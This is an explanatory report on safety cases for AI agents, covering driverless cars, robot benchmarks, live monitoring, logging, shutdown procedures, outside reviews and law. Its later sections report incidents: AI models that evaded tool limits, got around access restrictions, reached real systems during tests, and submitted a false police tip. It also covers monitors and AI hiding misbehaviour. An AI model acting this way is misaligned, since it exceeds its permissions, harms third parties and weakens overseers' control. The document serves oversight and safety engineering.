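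Speed also affects how badly a collision hurts. The energy of a moving object is ½mv², so the 200-kilogram robot carries 400 joules at 2 metres per second but only 100 at half that speed. A robot arm that works beside people may need a force limit as well, since it has to touch things to do its job. That limit should depend on which part of the body the arm could hit, because a push that is harmless to a shoulder could injure an eye.

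### What driverless cars offer

Driverless cars are probably the best-documented machines that operate among the public and rely on learned models. The US standard UL 4600 requires their developers to write a safety case. According to UL's *Intent and key principles*, the standard prescribes the topics that the case must address but sets no pass mark or acceptable level of risk. The standard's scope statement, reproduced in GlobalSpec's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient".

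*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that under UL 4600, a vehicle is safe if its remaining risk is acceptable as defined by its own safety case. The company that writes the case therefore has considerable freedom to decide what "safe" means. But UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, which continuously check the case against data from the fleet, as *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) describes. For example, if a case assumed that cars leave cyclists at least 1.5 metres of room, an indicator could count how often they don't.

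Aurora (2023), which develops driverless trucks, has published the framework for its safety case. The top claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it:

- Proficient: the vehicle is acceptably safe in normal operation.
- Fail-safe: it is acceptably safe when something breaks.
- Continuously improving: the company evaluates and resolves safety issues that pose an unreasonable risk.
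- Resilient: the vehicle is acceptably safe despite foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events.
- Trustworthy: the company that runs it is trustworthy.

Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) covers fault detection, redundancy and the minimal risk condition under the heading of failing safely. The report's claim about the company is also useful, because a truck's safety depends partly on whether managers act on bad news.

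Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has published its method for building a safety case but not the full case. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) divides the hazards into those of the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour and the service around it, such as the remote staff who advise a car when its software can't resolve a situation. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the 12 criteria that Waymo uses to decide whether a new version is ready. These include predicted crash rates, cybersecurity, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, and compliance with traffic rules.

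One of Waymo's criteria covers improper stops, slow driving and strandings, in which someone has to retrieve the car. Waymo sets target rates for these events and considers how much they delay other traffic or add to the risk of a crash. A developer that counted every stop as safe would miss these delays and risks.

A Waymo safety board weighs the 12 results and can approve a version for certain places, release it gradually or cap the fleet's mileage. Waymo doesn't combine the results into one probability, because it thinks a full numerical total can't yet be achieved for a system this complex. The 2025 paper gives no numerical targets, so outsiders can't tell how strict the criteria are.

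### How safe are Waymo's cars?

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares the number of crashes they had with the number it would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. Some of the counts below are calculated from its published percentages.

| Crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
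|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury when one vehicle runs into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

The reduction in serious crashes is large, even allowing for the small numbers. If the expected figure of 58 is right, the three observed crashes are consistent with a true reduction of about 85% to 99%.

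The reduction is smallest for rear-end crashes. These account for nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes and include any in which another driver hit a Waymo car stopped in the road. The figures count crashes regardless of fault and don't show how many followed an unnecessary stop.

The human group is everyone who drives in those areas, including people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but not for the time of day. The comparison leaves out motorways and combines many versions of the software. None of the cities has much snow. Analysts cited in Quartz (2026) also note that the cars use only roads Waymo has mapped in advance.

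Waymo has driven almost as far as the 275 million death-free miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but says it still has too few miles to compare deaths. Waymo did the analysis itself, but used methods from peer-reviewed papers and published the data for others to check.

These results are good evidence that the cars have reduced injuries where they operate. They don't establish that the next version will be safe, or that the cars would be safe in a snowstorm. Waymo uses the results to check its safety case after release, not to replace it.

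Regulators may also expect more than an improvement on the average driver. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the regulation as built around a safety case. A system must drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Waymo's crash comparison doesn't test that directly, but some of its simulated tests do something similar by comparing the car with a model of a sober, attentive driver.

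### Testing robots run by AI models

Many new robots use a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. Researchers have usually scored these models by how often they complete a task, so a robot that knocks over a kettle on its way to the right cup gets full marks. *SafeCasa* (2026), a set of tests for household robots, separates safety from success, which gives four possible outcomes. Here are invented results for two robots that each attempt 100 tasks:

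| Outcome | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Completes the task safely | 70 | 60 |
| Completes the task unsafely | 15 | 2 |
| Fails safely | 10 | 37 |
| Fails unsafely | 5 | 1 |

Robot A completes 85% of its tasks and Robot B 62%. Robot A also has the higher safe-success rate, which counts only tasks completed safely and which *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends as the main measure. But Robot A acts dangerously in 20 attempts and Robot B in only three. An operator therefore needs all four numbers, as well as the severity of each failure.

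*SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) adds safety scores to two existing sets of robot tests by checking records of how the robot moved, and it covers 24 models. In one experiment, the researchers used the scores to further train the model π0.5, which raised the share of safe runs from 85.0% to 90.8%. Unsafe runs fell by more than a third, but about one in 11 runs was still unsafe. The experiment covered only one model and one group of tasks, so other robots may improve more or less.

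*ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), which has 66 basic scenarios, found that weaker models fail more dangerously than strong ones, so a weak model can't be relied on to fail harmlessly, for example by not moving. Changes to the scene or the camera image reduced safety far more than changes to the instruction's wording. The retailer should therefore test more with glare, clutter and moved shelves than with different ways of asking for a box.

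A second model that watches for danger may not solve the problem. *SafeCasa* trained models to recognise unsafe behaviour and concluded that reliable detection remains difficult in realistic tasks. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) tested ten models, some trained on examples from a collection of 19,700 collision-free demonstrations, and still found fundamental weaknesses. Such demonstrations may teach a robot little about how to respond when something goes wrong.

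### Graded levels of trustworthiness

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, published in July 2026, proposes six levels that describe how well the evidence supports a robot's use. The warehouse examples below are invented.

| Level | What the operator has to show | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Nothing yet | The robot appears in a promotional video |
| T1: constrained | Independent limits on speed, force and workspace, with constant human supervision | It follows a fixed route behind a fence |
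| T2: partial | Selected skills work under monitoring, and a person can step in quickly | It picks up boxes while an employee watches |
| T3: conditional | The robot can do a whole task in tested conditions, and recognises in time when it should stop or ask for help | It fetches approved types of box from one aisle |
| T4: high | It can do several tasks and handle foreseeable failures without immediate help, even if the model or network fails | It works overnight throughout the warehouse |
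| T5: sustained | The operator has a process that keeps the evidence valid as the robot, its tasks and its surroundings change | It returns to work with a new gripper after the retailer repeats the relevant tests |

The survey assesses five things: ability, remaining risk, the reliability of the whole machine, the quality of the evidence, and how the operator manages the robot in use. The weakest of those that matter for safety sets the robot's level. A robot with an impressive general-purpose model could therefore stay at T1, while a simple industrial machine with thorough evidence reaches T4.

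A level applies to one robot doing one job in one place, and the robot can lose it after an incident or a change of tools. According to the survey, the levels aren't a certification scheme, and numerical thresholds are left to each industry's standards. Until those thresholds exist, two companies could claim the same level based on very different evidence.

### What carries over to software agents

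The idea of an operating domain applies well to both robots and software agents. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that "indoor operation" is too broad a description for a robot, because it leaves out the tools, the loads and how close people will be. "Customer service" is similarly too broad for a software agent, so the retailer should name the records, tools and kinds of request it has tested.

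Software agents also need a planned fallback state. If the harness simply shuts down the database agent during a batch of merges, the outbox may still send emails about merges that never happened. The harness should instead roll back any unfinished transaction, hold the emails, cancel the agent's credential and give an employee a list of the remaining tickets.

Field monitoring is useful for both, especially when it includes near misses. A robot's operator can count sudden braking and abnormal contact, and the retailer can count blocked deletions and merges that staff had to correct. An increase may reveal a problem before anyone loses a record.

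The evidence from driverless cars is harder to reproduce for other agents. Driving is a fairly narrow task, and the police have recorded human crashes for decades. Few companies know how often their employees merge the wrong customer records, so most have no human error rate to compare with an agent's. Even robots differ from cars, because they have to touch things on purpose and follow open-ended instructions.

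A verified controller is also much harder to build for an agent that can run any command, because software has no equivalent of the known physics that governs a robot. Engineers can measure the speed, brakes, load and floor that determine a robot's stopping distance, but the effect of a command depends on other software, which may have changed overnight.

The retailer's cap of 20 merges and deletions a day works like a speed limit, but a program enforces it, and an employee with the right password could raise it to 20,000 in seconds.

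## What keeps the safety case valid after deployment, and who checks it?

If an employee raised the retailer's daily cap on merges and deletions from 20 to 20,000, every test result in the safety case would still be accurate, but the case would describe a system that no longer exists. The retailer needs a way to notice such changes, stop the agent and have someone outside the project check the changed system.

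### Why the case expires

British offshore operators must thoroughly review their safety cases at least every five years, and need the regulator's acceptance before they make a material change. These rules suit an oil platform, whose steel and pipework change slowly. But an agent's supplier may replace the model within months, and an employee can rewrite the agent's instructions in an afternoon.

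| Change | What it puts in doubt | What the retailer should do before relying on the case again |
|---|---|---|
| New model | How often the agent proposes destructive actions | Return to read-only work and replay past tickets |
| New instructions in the prompt | The same, and how often the agent stops to ask | Replay the kinds of ticket that the instructions affect |
| New or updated tool | The list of hazards | Repeat the hazard analysis for that tool |
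| Wider permissions or higher caps | The most damage the agent could do | Recalculate the maximum and attempt every forbidden action again |
| New users or data | Whether the tests resemble live work | Build new tests from recent tickets |
| New reviewer, or a new approval screen | How many destructive proposals the reviewer misses | Send another batch of fake proposals |

The retailer should compare each new version with the one in the safety case, not with last week's version, because ten small edits to the instructions may each look harmless but together make a cautious agent hasty. Other changes happen without anyone deciding on them. Attackers learn new tricks, and reviewers who have seen few mistakes start to read less carefully. If the safety case expires on a fixed date, such as the end of each 13-week period, someone has to look for these changes.

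A safety case that relies on a model's lack of ability stays valid for a particularly short time. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) notes that some of the abilities that could make a model dangerous, such as awareness of its own situation, also make it more useful, so its developer is working to improve them. The reviewers wanted the case to state how long it would remain valid and what behaviour would invalidate it.

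### Tying claims to live measurements

In 2015 Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed dynamic safety cases, which engineers update throughout a system's life using data from its operation. Each important claim has a measurement, a threshold and an action that follows if the measurement crosses the threshold. The retailer's might look like this:

| Claim | Live measurement | Result that suspends merges and deletions |
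|---|---|---|
| The agent proposes at most 1 destructive action in 10,000 | Destructive proposals that the reviewer rejects or staff find later | 6 in 13 weeks |
| The reviewer misses at most 11% of them | Fake proposals | 17 missed out of 100 |
| At most 1 restore in 3,000 fails | Automatic rehearsals | 2 failures in 1,000 |
| Staff notice a missing record within five days on average | Deliberate deletions of test records | An average of eight days over ten deletions |
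| The agent can't reach the backups | An attempt from the agent's account before each job | 1 success |

The first four thresholds allow for chance variation. If the agent made exactly 1 destructive proposal per 10,000 actions, the retailer should expect 2.6 in 13 weeks, and would see six or more about 5% of the time. The other three thresholds have similar false alarm rates, so a system that only just met all four targets would have roughly a one in six chance of being suspended unnecessarily at least once. The retailer could reduce the disruption by letting the agent keep making address corrections during a suspension.

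These measurements are slow to detect moderate changes. If the rate of destructive proposals doubled, the retailer would still see fewer than six such proposals in 58% of 13-week periods. A tenfold rise would produce six in about three weeks. Live data therefore can't replace the tests that should follow a known change of model.

The time staff take to notice a loss needs as much attention as the agent's error rate. With 60 days of backups, the retailer's risk was just under its limit of 1 in 10,000. If staff began to take an average of ten days to notice a missing record instead of five, the risk would rise to 8 in 10,000 with no change in the agent's behavior.

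Some observations should suspend the agent immediately, without waiting for a count:

- The retailer permanently loses a record.
- The agent takes an action that the permissions should have blocked.
- The agent uses a credential that the harness didn't issue to it.
- An action appears in the database but not in the log.
- The sandbox's configuration differs from the approved version.
- The supplier reports a serious fault, or changes the model without notice.

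On 23 July 2026, Anthropic began searching its records of cybersecurity tests and stopped all such tests the same day, after finding signs that Claude might have reached real systems. But the earliest of the three incidents it then disclosed dated from April. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) proposes measuring this kind of delay, which it calls "invalidation latency". For the retailer, it would be the time between an assumption in the safety case becoming false and the responsible employee finding out.

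### What to log

Suppose a customer complains that her orders have disappeared. To find out why, the retailer needs more than a list of the agent's tool calls. For each consequential action, the log should contain:

- the versions of the model, instructions, harness, tools and permissions
- the user, the task, the agent and any sub-agent involved
- the records and documents the agent had read, and when
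- the exact request, the rule that allowed or blocked it, and the result
- the person or model that approved it, what the approval screen displayed, and how long the decision took
- the values before and after the change
- the issue, use and cancellation of each credential
- any alarm, and what staff did about it.

The time each approval took can show whether reviewers have stopped reading. The retailer can use the record of what the agent had read to tell whether the model misinterpreted correct information or acted sensibly on an outdated copy of the database.

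The agent must not be able to edit this log. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, argues that operators should treat an agent's outputs, including its reasoning, as untrusted, and secure the software that records them. Recent agents have been fairly bad at hiding misbehaviour, but a log that is reliable only while that remains true would be weak evidence. The retailer should collect entries directly from the harness, the database and the firewall, and store them in an account that the agent can't use.

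A detailed log is also a second copy of customers' personal information. The retailer can reduce the privacy risk by storing references to records where possible, encrypting old values and limiting who can read them. It still has to keep the log long enough for even the slowest plausible investigation to begin.

### How to stop the agent

Closing the agent's chat window may do nothing to a script it has already started. A complete shutdown takes several steps:

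1. The harness refuses new tool calls from the agent and its sub-agents, and cancels any scheduled jobs.
2. The credential service cancels their credentials, and the database closes their open connections.
3. The outbox holds any unsent emails, and the harness rolls back unfinished transactions.
4. Staff save the logs and a copy of the sandbox before anyone restarts it.
5. A named employee decides what to repair and whether the agent may resume.

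Cancelling a credential doesn't always work immediately, because some services accept it until it expires without checking whether the issuer has cancelled it. If a credential lasts 15 minutes, an agent that makes one call a second could make up to 900 more calls after the cancellation. The retailer can prevent this by having the database reject the agent's login directly.

An alarm also doesn't stop an agent by itself. Rein links to an OpenAI report of an agent that reached an outside chatbot. A monitor flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. The retailer should rehearse the whole shutdown, including at night, and time it from the first forbidden action to the last change the agent can make. Anyone on duty should be able to stop the agent without asking permission, since an unnecessary stop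 usually does much less harm than a late one.

### Who is accountable?

When an employee approves a change, others can question, retrain or discipline that employee. Dykstra argues that an agent's approval makes nobody responsible unless the organisation has designed the system to assign responsibility. People also tend to admit when they don't know something, while a model may sound just as confident when its answer has no basis.

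The retailer can name a manager who owns the safety case and has the authority to suspend it. Someone else should own the backups, so that one person's mistake is less likely to affect both. The reviewer is responsible for decisions on proposals only if the retailer provides enough time and information to make them. It would be unfair to blame the reviewer for approving the deletion of record 4471 if the screen didn't show the customer's recent orders.

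The retailer can't detect every change to a rented model, so its contract should require the supplier to give notice of new versions, report serious faults promptly and provide access to records after an incident. Someone must also be responsible for each connection between companies. Before the summer's break-ins, neither Anthropic nor the company that built its test environments knew that the environments had live internet access.

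### The false police tip

Anthropic's October 2026 disclosures are a test of how quickly a developer notices an agent's mistakes on other people's systems. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, got around restrictions on data that required payment or an access token, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on a tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the break-ins it had reported earlier.

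In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was supposed to invent example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. It reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a tip. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the site contained no description of the killer.

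The model had instructions never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms. Gaps like this are the usual weakness of a list of forbidden actions. A harness that blocked all form submissions by default would probably have stopped the tip.

The model submitted the tip on 18 July. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on Wednesday 7 October. The delay was 81 days, though The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) describes it as two months. It includes the time Anthropic took to discover the submission and the time it took to report it. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

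The tip did little harm because the website marked it as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. Anthropic's own safeguards played no part in this. The retailer's recovery plan would fail after the same delay, because the last good copy of a deleted record expires after 60 days.

An earlier incident took even longer to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that one of the break-ins happened in January 2026 and that the company discovered it only in August, while gathering records to share with METR. Anthropic had held the evidence for seven months. The retailer should therefore not only keep its log for investigations but also search it every day for a few specific problems, such as a deletion without an approval.

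Anthropic announced in its October disclosure that it had turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. It was also changing its training to make the behaviour less likely. Turning off access is more useful for a safety case because it doesn't depend on the training working.

### Outside reviews of Anthropic

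A company that has missed its own mistakes for months may also miss the flaws in its safety case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) resembles a safety case, with numbered claims about the risk from the company's models. It claims, for example, that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly and that Anthropic's analysis of possible threats is sufficient. It makes separate claims about reversible and irreversible threats. It also includes a review by Claude, which can find errors but is not independent.

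In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR tentatively agreed that there was a low risk of catastrophe from models pursuing aims their developer didn't intend. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. The conclusion is therefore temporary, because the models will become more capable. The reviewers also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

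The October review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or remove parts of the text, but removed nothing. On 15 October it announced a closer arrangement. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's and would publish its conclusions.

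In November, METR reviewed another part of the August report, on the risks of AI speeding up research, with much greater access. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion that this kind of risk was very low.

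Greater access improved METR's assessment but left the public with less evidence to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say that Anthropic had removed evidence behind them.

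In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to restrain Anthropic. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges notes that some personal relationships of this kind would require an auditor to withdraw from a case.

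METR has published disagreements with Anthropic, which is some evidence that it doesn't simply endorse what it reviews. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Britain's offshore regulator can stop a platform from legally operating by refusing to accept its safety case. METR can only publish its concerns, and Anthropic can end its access. Anthropic and other companies have promised in a White House accord to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but this doesn't commit them to act on the findings.

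Outside testers have also found gaps in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents.

### What reviewers need from the developer

The external review of Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro shows that outsiders can find a lot without privileged access. Six people spent about a day a week on it for three months. They had little contact with Google DeepMind and worked mainly from published documents. One assumption in the case was that a model can cause severe harm by scheming only if it has both awareness of its situation and the stealth of a top human expert.

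The reviewers looked for cases in which someone had caused severe harm without any stealth, and found two:

- In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the company over $460 million.
- In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers.

In both cases, an ordinary change made with enough access got past ordinary controls without anyone needing to hide anything. These examples weaken the argument that a model would need exceptional stealth to do similar damage, but they don't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was likely to do so.

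The scope and purpose of the case were also unclear. It covered "internal deployment", but didn't make clear whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services such as Search and Android. The reviewers couldn't tell whether "the model" included its tools, memory and other software. They also couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had written it only as research.

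The review recommends that developers supply several things the published case lacked:

- the decision that the case supports
- a definition of the harm, and a reason for the acceptable level of risk
- a description of the system and where it will operate
- the hazard analysis and the safety requirements that follow from it
- the period for which the case is valid, and what would end it sooner.

A retailer could give an outside reviewer all of these in a few dozen pages. The reviewer should list the ways customer records could be lost before reading the retailer's list, because people who start with someone else's list tend to miss what it leaves out. The Google DeepMind reviewers used a similar method and praised the company for publishing enough of its argument to make the review possible.

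### What the law requires

As of December 2026, none of the main AI laws or standards listed below requires a safety case for an agent like the retailer's. Most new US duties apply to companies that develop the most capable models, not to businesses that connect those models to databases.

| Law or standard | Who it covers | Main requirements | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Suppliers and deployers | Logs, human oversight and monitoring | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
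| EU AI Act: models with systemic risk | Developers | Assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large developers | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
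| NIST's agent standards | Anyone who chooses to use them | Work on security, identity and ways for agents to communicate | In development |
| Singapore's agent framework | Organisations that use agents | Limits on access, human accountability, testing and monitoring | Voluntary |

The EU AI Act has the most detailed rules on oversight and logging, but only for uses it classes as high-risk, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets credit. The supplier has to build a system that records events automatically and that people can understand, override and stop. The deployer has to assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works, and suspend it if it appears to present a serious risk. Both have to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. That might have been too short for Anthropic's January incident, because the investigation began in August.

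These rules were due to apply to most high-risk uses in August 2026. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of regulated products such as machinery. An agent that merges duplicate customer records is probably not high-risk, but it might well be if the retailer let it decide which customers could buy on credit. A deployer that changes a system's purpose in this way can also take on the supplier's duties.

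The EU's voluntary code of practice comes close to requiring a safety case for the most capable general-purpose models. Developers that sign it agree to justify why a model's systemic risks are acceptable and to describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The justification covers the model's risks but does not cover a customer's decision to give the model a database password.

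California's SB 53 concentrates on catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The law probably wouldn't have required a report of the false police tip or the loss of a retailer's entire database. Illinois's law goes further on outside checks. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

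The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government body, launched an initiative on agent standards in February 2026. One of its projects covers how to identify agents and control what they may do, which would help a retailer work out who authorised a deletion. NIST's standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. Singapore's framework is aimed most directly at businesses that use agents, but is also voluntary.

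General laws still apply to those businesses. Under European and British data protection law, a retailer that accidentally loses customer records may have to report the breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product, so people can claim compensation for some kinds of harm from defective software without proving that its maker was negligent.

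Courts are also deciding who is responsible. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer after its website's chatbot gave him wrong advice about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Developers face claims too. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Either side in such disputes could use a safety case as evidence. A court might ask the retailer to explain, for example, if it had recorded a defeater and left it unanswered for a year.

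Laws for other dangerous systems require safety cases. The new United Nations regulation for driverless vehicles relies on one, and British offshore law has since the 1990s. An agent that drives a car may therefore need a safety case, but one that can delete a hospital's appointments may not, unless the hospital's regulator requires it.

### Would mandatory cases become paperwork?

A law could require every company that gives an agent consequential powers to write a safety case. Critics expect companies to buy a standard document, put their name on it and leave the agent unchanged. Large cases are also difficult to check. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) cites an air traffic control case that may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers of cases this long sometimes check the presentation and neglect the argument. They also usually know less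 about the system than the people who wrote the case.

Language models could make this worse by producing hundreds of plausible pages in an hour, but they may also help reviewers. Yu and colleagues had four models review safety cases against established criteria and found them useful assistants. Some of the models' comments were invented or too general to help, so the researchers concluded that people were still necessary. A model would save the reviewer time by checking whether every claim has evidence attached, but someone still has to find out whether the evidence is true.

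Defenders of mandatory safety cases reply that independent assessors can make it harder to pass off paperwork as safety. British offshore operators must get a safety case accepted and also have independent, competent people verify that safety-critical equipment is suitable and stays in good condition. An inspector who switches on a fire pump can find that no water comes out, even if the company's documents describe the pump convincingly.

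The Nimrod aircraft's safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave's review criticised QinetiQ for supporting the case without checking it properly. An assessor therefore needs time, expertise and access as well as formal independence, and should report to someone other than the manager who wants the agent in use. The power to delay a release would also help, because a company in a hurry could otherwise acknowledge the assessor's concerns and release the agent anyway.

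A legal requirement should also depend on what the agent can do. Requiring a 500-page case for an agent that drafts replies would waste money and probably encourage copying. At the retailer, an assessor could learn a lot in a few days by tracing a past merge through the log, trying to delete a backup with the agent's credential, and removing a test record without telling the staff. If nobody notices the missing record within 60 days, the assessor has found a serious fault that more documentation would not fix.
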